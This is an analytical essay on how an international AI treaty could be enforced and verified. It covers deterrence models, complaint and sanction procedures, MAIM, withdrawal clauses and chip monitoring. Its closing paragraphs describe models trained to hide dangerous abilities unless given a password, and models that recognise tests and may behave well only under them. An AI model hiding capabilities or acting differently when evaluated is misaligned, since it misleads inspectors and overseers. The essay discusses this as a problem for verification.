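Fear of retaliation probably helped keep the best-armed powers from using gas against each other in the Second World War. Nobody can say how much it contributed, because masks, military habit and stigma also discouraged the use of gas, and there has been only one such war. The case for the legal exception is much weaker. Ethiopia and Iran had the right to retaliate but no gas to retaliate with, and Britain feared German gas even though Germany had made no reservation. There is no good evidence that a reservation, as distinct from the weapons behind it, prevented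 an attack in any of these wars.

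## Retaliation, enforcement and withdrawal in an AI agreement

Any party to an AI agreement could gain by secretly breaking it. Whether it would try depends on how much it would gain, how likely the others are to notice, and what they could do about it. A standard game theory model for this kind of problem gives a rough idea of how good detection has to be.

### When restraint pays

Two states promise not to build a banned system. In each period, say six months, each state either keeps the promise or secretly breaks it. The payoffs per period are:

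- R for each state if both keep the promise
- T for a state that cheats while the other keeps the promise
- P for each state if both race openly to build the system

Each state gets a higher payoff from cheating while the other complies (T) than from mutual restraint (R), but both do worse in a race (P) than under mutual restraint. A payoff in the next period counts for d times as much as the same payoff now. A state that cheats is caught with probability q in each period, and after that both states race permanently.

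1. A state that always keeps its promise gets R + dR + d²R + …, which adds up to R/(1−d).
2. A state that cheats until caught gets V. It collects T now. Next period it is either caught, and gets P from then on, or still undetected and back where it started. So V = T + d × [q × P/(1−d) + (1−q) × V].
3. Solving for V gives V = [T + dqP/(1−d)] / [1 − d(1−q)].
4. Restraint pays if R/(1−d) is at least V, which simplifies to q ≥ (T−R)(1−d) / (d(R−P)).

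With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, q must be at least 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11. Even at that low rate, where cheating would go undetected for nine periods on average, a government wouldn't gain by cheating, because the race that follows detection never ends. The result depends heavily on patience. A government that cared only half as much about the next period as about this one (d = 0.5) would cheat unless detection were certain.

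The calculation so far assumes that a secret project never succeeds. Suppose instead that it has a chance w in each period of winning outright, after which the other state can no longer respond. The chance that detection, victory or both happen in a given period is q + w − qw, so detection comes no later than victory with probability q/(q + w − qw). This slightly overstates the treaty's protection, since it counts a cheat caught in the same period that it wins as caught in time.

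| Chance of victory per period (w) | Chance of detection in time if q = 0.11 | q needed if victory is worth 10 a period for good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 71% | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 38% | 0.48 |

The last column shows how much a decisive prize raises the required detection rate. If victory were worth nothing because the system would also destroy its builder, the required rate would fall. At w = 0.05 a detection rate of 0.04 would be enough, and at w = 0.2 a government would not cheat even if nobody were watching. Whether governments cheat may therefore depend more on what they believe about the system than on how well they monitor each other.

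The numbers are invented, and the model is heavily simplified. It has no false alarms. If an honest treaty had a 5% chance per period of collapsing over a mistaken accusation, it would have a 40% chance of ending within ten periods. The model also treats w as constant, whereas a real project gets closer to success the longer it runs, so early detection matters more than late detection. It has only two players, each acting as a single decision-maker, and no companies that might cheat without their government's knowledge. It also assumes that the injured state is willing and able to race, which is doubtful for some of the systems a treaty might cover.

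### Answering in kind

A state that retaliates in kind builds or uses the banned system itself. This threat is fairly believable for autonomous weapons. If a treaty banned only their use, armies could keep drones with an autonomous mode and switch it on when the enemy did. The harm would fall mostly on the enemy. But as with poison gas, an army could also use a stock kept for retaliation to strike first.

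The threat also fails against a state that expects to win the race. In the model, both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. But a state with much better military drones than its neighbour may prefer the race, and the neighbour's threat to join it would then not deter that state.

Cyber tools are similar, but a state must also work out who attacked it before it retaliates. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney warn that an advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. A state might then retaliate against the wrong country and start a second conflict. Still, a government that can trace an attack can respond with its own cyber tools at little risk to itself, unless its economy depends more on computers than the attacker's does.

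None of this applies to a system that could escape its builder's control. Suppose China discovers a secret American superintelligence project and starts its own in response. If each project independently has a 10% chance of ending in disaster for everyone, China's response raises the total risk, including to itself, from 10% to 19%. Washington could foresee this, so it might not believe a Chinese threat to respond that way.

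A government that thinks fears of superintelligence are exaggerated could credibly threaten to build it. So the states most worried about superintelligence, which are also the most likely to want the treaty, would have the least credible threat.

Retaliating by racing to develop AI might also come too late, because a state that had honored the agreement would already have lost ground to a secret project. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

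### Complaints and who decides them

Drafters therefore need responses that don't involve building the banned system. Under Article XI of MIRI's draft, the response begins with a complaint:

1. The complaining party notifies the suspected party, the director of the treaty's technical body and the Executive Council.
2. The suspected party must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
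3. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complaining party can take it to the Executive Council, which may share information, commission a technical report, hold closed sessions or call an inspection.
4. If the council finds a violation, it may demand extra monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the use of force under Article XII.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a reply. Scher and colleagues shortened this to five because AI moves quickly, and say that even five days may be too long. They hope that parties will wait for a ruling before acting alone, but admit that no agreement can force them to.

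A bigger problem is that either of the council's first two members, the United States and China, could block a finding against itself. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, they would take these decisions by unanimous consensus, and nothing in Article XI stops an accused member from voting. The procedure would therefore work best against small countries, although the United States and China are the two states most able to break the agreement in a dangerous way.

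*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this by giving the council 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and letting a majority decide most questions. Eight members could then find the United States or China in breach, which neither country is likely to accept easily. A simple compromise would be to keep the two-member council for setting policy and let a panel that excludes the accused decide whether a breach took place. The panel's finding would settle whether the other parties were entitled to respond, though it would not force anyone to obey.

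Miotti's draft is much milder. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and report suspected development of dangerous systems to the Security Council. They must also prepare and test emergency plans for halting a training run, which would help a government stop its own companies. The draft provides no way to deal with a government that doesn't want to stop them, particularly one with a Security Council veto.

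### Sanctions and countermeasures

Sanctions have an advantage over a race because the state imposing them does not have to build anything dangerous, but they probably hurt the cheating state less. If sanctions left the cheating state in the model with a payoff of 2 per period, instead of the 1 it would get from a race, the detection rate needed to deter cheating would double to 0.22.

Sanctions have a mixed record of limiting nuclear programmes. Scher and colleagues note that the UN lifted most of its sanctions on Iran after Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme, but concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's programme. Restricting chip supplies would give more leverage over AI than sanctions gave in either case, because most AI chips depend on one designer, Nvidia, one manufacturer, TSMC, and one maker of the essential lithography machines, ASML. Cutting off a country's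 supply would slow the growth of its computing capacity, but would not affect the chips it already owned.

The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips without a treaty, so it has less left to threaten if China violates one. It could offer to relax the restrictions while China complied, so that China would risk losing the added access by violating the treaty.

Many sanctions need no legal justification. A state may refuse visas or stop buying another's goods as long as it has not promised otherwise. If it has, for example in a trade agreement, it may be able to break that promise as a countermeasure. The UN's International Law Commission set out the main conditions in 2001, and most lawyers treat them as a fair statement of the law:

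- The other state must have broken an obligation first.
- The injured state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.
- The measure must be proportionate, must aim to bring the offender back into compliance, and must stop when it does.
- As far as possible, it must leave the suspended obligation able to resume.
- It may not involve the threat or use of force.

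These conditions fit an AI treaty fairly well. If China trained a model above the limit, the United States could freeze Chinese state assets or suspend a technology agreement. But it would struggle to justify training an equally large model, because nobody can reliably undo the training once copies of the model exist.

A state outside the treaty that never promised to limit its training has not breached it, so other states can respond only with measures that would be lawful anyway. Even among parties to the treaty, it is unclear whether those not directly injured by a breach may take countermeasures, a question the commission left open. An AI treaty could settle this for its own members by declaring that a breach "injures every party".

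Sabotage by computer is near the limit of what counts as a lawful countermeasure. A program that interrupts a training run without doing lasting damage might qualify. But many lawyers consider Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, a use of force.

### Protective Actions

Article XII of MIRI's draft goes well beyond countermeasures. It lets a party take "Protective Actions" against any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, if there is "credible evidence" that it is breaking, or is about to break, the treaty's limits to build superintelligence. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

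The article allows force only as a last resort. Except in emergencies, a party must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker may not use it to seize territory or change a government. The attacker must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, though it may delay this for security reasons. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, once the other side has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the hardware, or once the attacker itself decides that the threat is over.

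A single party judges whether the evidence is credible before an action is taken, and the Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. If that party is the United States or China, its vote can also block an unfavourable review.

In the article's most unusual promise, parties agree not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. For example, China would promise in advance not to retaliate if American missiles hit a Chinese data centre in a strike that met the article's requirements. China could always respond that the strike did not meet them. The promise also doesn't bind states outside the treaty.

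Scher and colleagues defend spelling all this out, although similar agreements usually leave the threat of force unstated. They consider the threat essential to making their agreement work, and think clear rules would both strengthen deterrence and limit abuse. They have a point about abuse, since states have bombed foreign weapons programmes without any treaty requiring them to publish their aims or to stop once they had achieved them.

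The main legal objection is that a treaty cannot authorise what the UN Charter forbids. Article 2(4) bans the threat or use of force between states, and Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other agreements. The ban has two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto that. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

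MIRI's draft relies on Article 51 and argues that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because of the scale and speed of the threat, but training a model is not an armed attack. Many governments accept a right to act against an attack that is about to happen, but the traditional test, from an American diplomatic note of the 1840s, requires that the need to act leave "no moment for deliberation". A training run that might produce a dangerous system in a year doesn't meet that test. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, although Israel said it had to act before Iraq could build a bomb.

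Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents. These show that states sometimes use force in this way, but other governments disputed the legality of both. Consent is a better argument for the draft. A state may allow foreign force on its territory, and the African Union's founding treaty of 2000 lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. Parties to an AI treaty could similarly agree to strikes in advance. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent still holds if the government withdraws it just before a strike, and it could not cover a state that had not joined the treaty.

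Even if such a strike were lawful, the condition for launching one is too broad. If the book version's presumption that unauthorised training aims at superintelligence applied here too, an oversized medical model would formally justify an attack, and only the requirement of proportionality would protect its owner. The duty to spare civilians is also weak, because it applies only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", whereas the law of war forbids attacks that do excessive harm to civilians regardless of the mission. A better clause would require independent technical confirmation before any physical strike and refer to the law of war instead of restating it in weaker terms.

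### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States could threaten sabotage without any treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, if one power tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded, and this threat should deter any power from trying. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may arise by default, and describes responses that escalate from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

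The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War nuclear standoff. But *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) stresses that MAIM threatens to stop a project before it finishes, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens. The saboteur therefore doesn't need to survive a first strike or even reveal its identity. MAIM also avoids the problem with retaliation in kind, because nobody responds to a dangerous system by building another.

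Critics have concentrated on when a state should act, whether sabotage would work, and whether the threat would deter anyone.

Hendrycks's example of a line that no state should cross is "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves time to intervene. They add that a deterrent can work without an exact line. For example, nobody has published how large a cyberattack on American infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has tested the threshold.

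Wildeford and Delaney use the same American policy to argue against MAIM, because sabotage can itself be deterred. The US nuclear posture review of 2018 suggested that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack could meet a nuclear response. China would run that risk if it sabotaged an American AI project, so its leaders might prefer to let the Americans get ahead.

MIRI questions how well sabotage would work. It notes that a developer can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved copy, and that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games its analyst had seen, China and the United States routinely sabotaged each other's projects and slowed them but never halted them, though these were only a small number of simulated conflicts. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI depends on enormous, hot, easily located data centres, on laboratories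 with poor security, and on a fragile supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years.

Delaying a secret project may be more valuable than MIRI acknowledges. If covert sabotage cut the project's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.1 per period, the chance of detecting it in time would rise from 38% to about 55%, even if detection methods did not improve. But a state that relied on this approach would have to keep sabotaging projects it had not yet identified, including lawful ones.

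The objection that seems hardest to answer comes from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, as reported by Hendrycks and Khoja. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or carries on and has it sabotaged, so it has little to lose by trying. To deter such a state, its rivals would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and MIRI considers such threats much more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a state that carries on would also have to pay to harden its data centres, and would reveal its intentions by doing so. These are real drawbacks, but they are small compared with the prize Hendrycks and Khoja themselves describe, the power to dominate every rival.

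All of this depends on seeing what a rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), worries that American spies might see China buying huge numbers of chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. They might also miss a new algorithm that needs few chips, much as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised many American officials in January 2025. If each side fears that the other is about to strike, both have a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these dangers but attribute them to the race for superintelligence, which would exist even without MAIM. They add that the threat of sabotage could push rivals into accepting inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs information about a project before it can credibly threaten to sabotage it.

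MIRI concluded that the line should come much earlier, at the production of chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. Its draft agreement, published seven months later, sets the line there. The draft keeps the threat of sabotage and adds agreed limits, an inspection system and a complaints procedure. This seems better than MAIM alone, since states would at least know what they were being threatened for, but it does not address the risk that the threat itself starts a war.

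### Suspending a treaty after a breach

A party that loses faith in a treaty can also stop performing it. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this after a material breach, meaning an unjustified rejection of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured one may suspend or end it. With more than two, there are three possibilities:

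- All the other parties together may suspend or end it, either for the offender alone or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend it between itself and the offender.
- Any other party may suspend it for itself if the breach "radically changes the position of every party".

The last rule suits arms control, where one secret arsenal can make everyone else's restraint pointless. The same reasoning applies to an AI treaty, but after one serious breach every party could claim to be free of the ban on training, and one dangerous project could become several. Article 60 has an exception for rules that protect people in humanitarian treaties, but it is doubtful that a limit on training compute would count as such a rule.

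Drafters can prevent a breach from freeing the other parties to race, because a treaty's own terms on breach override Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. MIRI's draft has no clause on suspension, but it could add one: "A breach by one party does not release any other party from Article I, but the others may suspend the benefits this agreement gives to the party in breach." The party in breach could then lose benefits such as access to monitored chips, without anyone gaining permission to race.

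### The "supreme interests" clause

Since the 1960s, arms treaties have usually let a party leave if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Both AI drafts copy this clause. Miotti's draft requires six months' notice and a statement of the events. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires a statement, but only three months' notice. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice but no statement. Adding that requirement would have no downside, and it would give the other parties stated reasons to respond to.

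A notice period can give other parties little warning of a withdrawal, as North Korea showed. In March 1993 it gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was resuming its withdrawal and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

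MIRI's draft is meant to make leaving nearly useless to a state that wants to race. During the twelve-month notice period, the departing state must send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to places the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, it can still be subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures go beyond what they found in earlier treaties. A government that meant to build superintelligence would leave without notice, or stay and cheat, rather than hand over its chips first. The clause would mainly bind honest states leaving for some other reason, and it might discourage such states from joining.

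They also mention more drastic options that their draft leaves out. American and Chinese officials could each hold a switch that could permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or the parties could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew from the treaty. These options would enforce the treaty without missiles, but each would give a rival power over part of a country's economy, and a hacker who gained control of the switch would have the same power.

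### Leaving the landmine treaty

Five European states have recently shown how withdrawal from a treaty works in practice. The Mine Ban Treaty, signed in Ottawa in 1997, forbids anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving it, and Finland followed in April. They said the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and they needed every available means of defending their borders. Russia never joined the treaty and has laid mines across much of Ukraine.

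| State | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

None of the withdrawing states accused another party of cheating. The danger came from a state outside the treaty, so the treaty's complaint procedures and the law on material breach were useless for persuading them to stay. In the model's terms, restraint had become less valuable to them, and better detection would not have changed that. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty, so the threat did not make withdrawal inevitable.

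Ukraine also wanted to leave but could not lawfully do so. Under Article 20 of the treaty, if a state is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice runs out, its withdrawal takes effect only when the conflict ends. Ukraine's president signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025. The following month the government instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation, arguing that it could not have foreseen such a war when it ratified in 2005.

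The treaty contains no right to suspend it. Ukraine could not rely on Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which allows suspension after a material breach, because Russia was not a party to the treaty and so could not have breached it. The Vienna Convention also allows suspension after a fundamental change of circumstances, but courts read that rule very narrowly, and a ban that applies "under any circumstances" was plainly written with war in mind. Several other parties objected to the suspension. Ukraine's legal argument looks weak, but its military position explains why it made it. A clause that prevents states from leaving during a war binds them when they most want to leave.

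Scher and colleagues at least address the problem that drove these states away, by proposing export controls and Protective Actions against countries outside the agreement. A less violent remedy would be to delay the treaty's limits until every state with large numbers of AI chips had joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a similar condition, which requires 44 named states to ratify it before it takes effect. It is still not in force nearly thirty years after it opened for signature.

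### Notice periods and breakout

Leaving the landmine treaty did not give anyone mines. Finland had destroyed about a million of them, so it had to buy or make new ones. With AI, a state could keep its chips under monitoring for years and redirect them in an afternoon. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s running at half their 16-bit capacity. They pass the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's draft bans training in less than six hours, and could do the following amounts of work within the periods that different texts allow:

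| Period | Length | Operations (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI draft, time to answer a complaint | 5 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, notice of withdrawal | 90 days | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Mine Ban Treaty and Miotti's draft, notice | 6 months | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |
| MIRI draft, notice | 12 months | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |

A state remains bound during its notice period, so it could not lawfully do any of this. But if the other states waited for a deadline to pass while the chips kept running, one site could pass the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in five days.

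Nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous breakout would need, or how long it would take. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months to years once AI systems do the research themselves. AI Frontiers cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which would take minutes, hours or days. Twelve months' notice of withdrawal would give other states time to respond to a slow breakout that began when the notice ended, but it wouldn't help against a fast one that began before then.

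The condition of the chips on the day a state decides to leave therefore matters more than how much notice it gives. Scher and colleagues recognise this weakness. If the parties dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving the others plenty of time to stop it. But the draft lets the chips remain so that people can keep using existing AI. A compromise would be to cut the power or network connections of a departing state's largest clusters within a day of its notice, while inspectors already on site watch. The state could reverse this if it changed its mind, which might make it easier to accept than handing the hardware to a rival.

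## Verifying each kind of clause

A government can complain about a secret AI project, impose sanctions over it or sabotage it only after detecting it. The chance of detecting a violation depends on the clause. Inspectors could already count the chips in a declared building, but nobody has a reliable way to prove that a soldier, rather than a program, chose a target.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, distinguishes two tasks. Inspectors must check that a state's declarations are true and that the state has declared everything. Nuclear inspectors learned the difference in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same site. In 1997 the agency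 adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work.

### Following new chips

A limit on training compute is easiest to check at the factory. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Inspectors at a fairly small number of plants could record each chip's serial number and track the chip to a declared data centre.

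The draft by Scher and colleagues gives parties 120 days to submit a register of their chip clusters, which they must update every 90 days. They must also give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chip. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, so an owner can't keep a working chip by reporting it as broken.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspectors to watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile and in some cases X-ray it. A chip is much easier to smuggle because it fits in a suitcase. Under the draft's rules, China's own chip factories would also have to let inspectors in or stop making AI chips.

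Ansari rates both chip registries and software that checks a chip's location as near-term, meaning that they need engineering work but no new research. To check the location, a server sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer.

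Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The key is the weak point, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

### Finding existing chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of data centres accounts for only 15% of the total, partly because it is limited to large sites that public sources can confirm. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace many of the rest and leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

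Inspectors can also look for buildings. The best clue is the cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as a site gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | 23 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing unusual; fits in a 12-metre container | About 8 months |

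The times assume 16-bit training at half the chips' capacity. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure depends on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records are similarly limited, because a steady load of 10 megawatts could come from a data centre, a smelter, a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. The records would give inspectors a list of places to visit.

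All this assumes that nobody is hiding the site. A government could put its chips inside a chemical works that already has cooling towers and a large electricity bill. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be hard to conceal.

A site of 10,000 chips would need only days to reach a low limit like the one in MIRI's draft, but about eight months to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP that several national laws and proposals use. A low limit is therefore safer if every party obeys it, but much harder to verify. MIRI's draft sets a low limit despite this difficulty. Verification should get easier over time, because a hidden stock of chips can't grow if inspectors track every new one, and AI chips usually last only a few years.

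Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings. Developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so a state could eventually replace one conspicuous data centre with dozens of ordinary-looking ones.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors need to know what kind of work declared chips are running. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Each layer is meant to verify compliance on its own once fully built, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

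| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs its own activity for confidential analysis | Parties must trust the chip's suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and inspectors re-run parts of declared jobs | Needs a separate computer that both sides trust |
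| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

The staff and intelligence methods could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on them.

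Sensors and re-running jobs would work together as a kind of bookkeeping:

1. The operator declares every job, with its code and data, and saves copies of the model at intervals during training.
2. Inspectors pick two consecutive copies and repeat the training between them on a trusted computer. If the result matches, that part of the declaration is probably true.
3. They estimate how many chip-hours all the declared jobs needed.
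4. They subtract this from the chip-hours available. Whatever remains could have gone into a hidden training run.

Inspectors can leave only a very small share of the computation unexplained. At half capacity, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations a year. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.06% of that. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, they could leave about 6% unexplained. An operator could also declare a badly written program that wastes chip time, then run an efficient version and use the time it saved. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a job could have run as an unsolved problem.

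Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty. A large reprocessing plant can separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1% amounts to 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as enough for one bomb. The IAEA therefore supplements bookkeeping with physical monitoring, and Scher and colleagues report that it has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

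### How soon the technology could be ready

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware on a four-step scale. Some methods get different ratings for different versions, but the main pattern is clear:

| Rating | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Deployable now | Site inspections, rough power monitoring, cloud billing records |
| Near-term | Chip registries, software location checks |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, off-switches in hardware |
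| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only after several governments approve it |

The lower half of this table contains most of the methods that would best help a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop features built into chips, and another four years before enough chips have them. By then, chip production may have spread to more countries, which would make it harder to require the features everywhere. The ratings are based on one author's reading of published work, without a survey of experts, and secret research may be further ahead.

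Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a secure processor added beside existing chips, which they think engineers could design and test in less than two years. Retrofitting would avoid the wait for new chips to replace old ones. The processor would still have to resist a government that could take it apart in a laboratory. Ansari argues that the processor only has to show signs of tampering, as an IAEA seal does, because even a powerful state can't secretly alter thousands of chips one at a time. A flaw planted at the factory is a more serious danger, since every chip would have it.

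Scher and colleagues propose keeping inspectors on site until better verification methods exist. If the inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and the inspectors would check that they stayed off. This would work with current technology, but the owner would lose the use of the chips.

### Routine visits and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives some idea of the staff an AI treaty would need. Its inspectors have typically made about 240 visits a year to chemical companies, out of roughly 5,000 sites open to inspection. That averages about one visit per plant every twenty years, though riskier plants are inspected more often. A company that wanted to make a banned chemical would still have reason to worry about a visit, but a data centre could finish a banned run between inspections. AI inspectors would therefore need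 to stay on site continuously or leave monitoring equipment behind.

Large data centres are few enough to monitor. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, including many that do no AI work. But the same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. MIRI's draft sets an even lower threshold, requiring monitoring of anything above 16 H100s.

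The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a "challenge inspection" of an undeclared site almost anywhere in another party's territory, and the host can't refuse. No party requested one in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser that found nothing would be embarrassed, might have revealed what its spies knew, and could expect a demand to inspect its own sites in return. States preferred to ask questions privately and, in Syria, to use special investigations.

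MIRI's draft copies the chemical convention's challenge inspections but makes them easier to block. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The draft instead requires the council's consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. If neither objected, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. That is long enough to delete a model or carry it away on a drive, but probably not to remove 10,000 chips unnoticed, especially since inspectors could search vehicles leaving the site.

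The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets the inspected country protect its secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers. An AI treaty could not copy that rule unchanged, because inspectors would be there to examine the computers.

### Testing capability

A treaty that restricts AI systems by capability needs inspectors who can test those systems. The inspectors would have to confirm that they had the right model, keep it from being stolen, and test it thoroughly enough to find out what it can do.

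Inspectors could check that the model in use is the one that was tested by comparing the two models' hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a sealed area of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, so that inspectors never see the weights and the owner never sees the test questions. Ansari reports that the sealed areas on AI chips don't yet work across the many chips a large model needs. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips could keep out a well-funded state.

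MIRI's draft provides that officials of its technical body will run the tests and that parties won't get access to models they didn't train. But another article requires the same body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. The body can also demand copies of models during monitored training. Read literally, the draft could require the body to give China an American company's unfinished model. The draft should exclude model weights from the duty to share.

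Even when inspectors have the right model, they may not see its real abilities. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution during it. A developer could similarly train a model to fail at dangerous tasks unless the request contained a password. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built models like this in 2024 and found that a little further training, sometimes on only a few good examples, often brought the hidden ability back. Inspectors should therefore have the right to retrain a copy of the model as well as send it questions.

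A model may also recognise a test even if nobody planned for it to. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of 1,000 test questions and records of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would falsely reassure inspectors, though a model can recognise a test without cheating on it.

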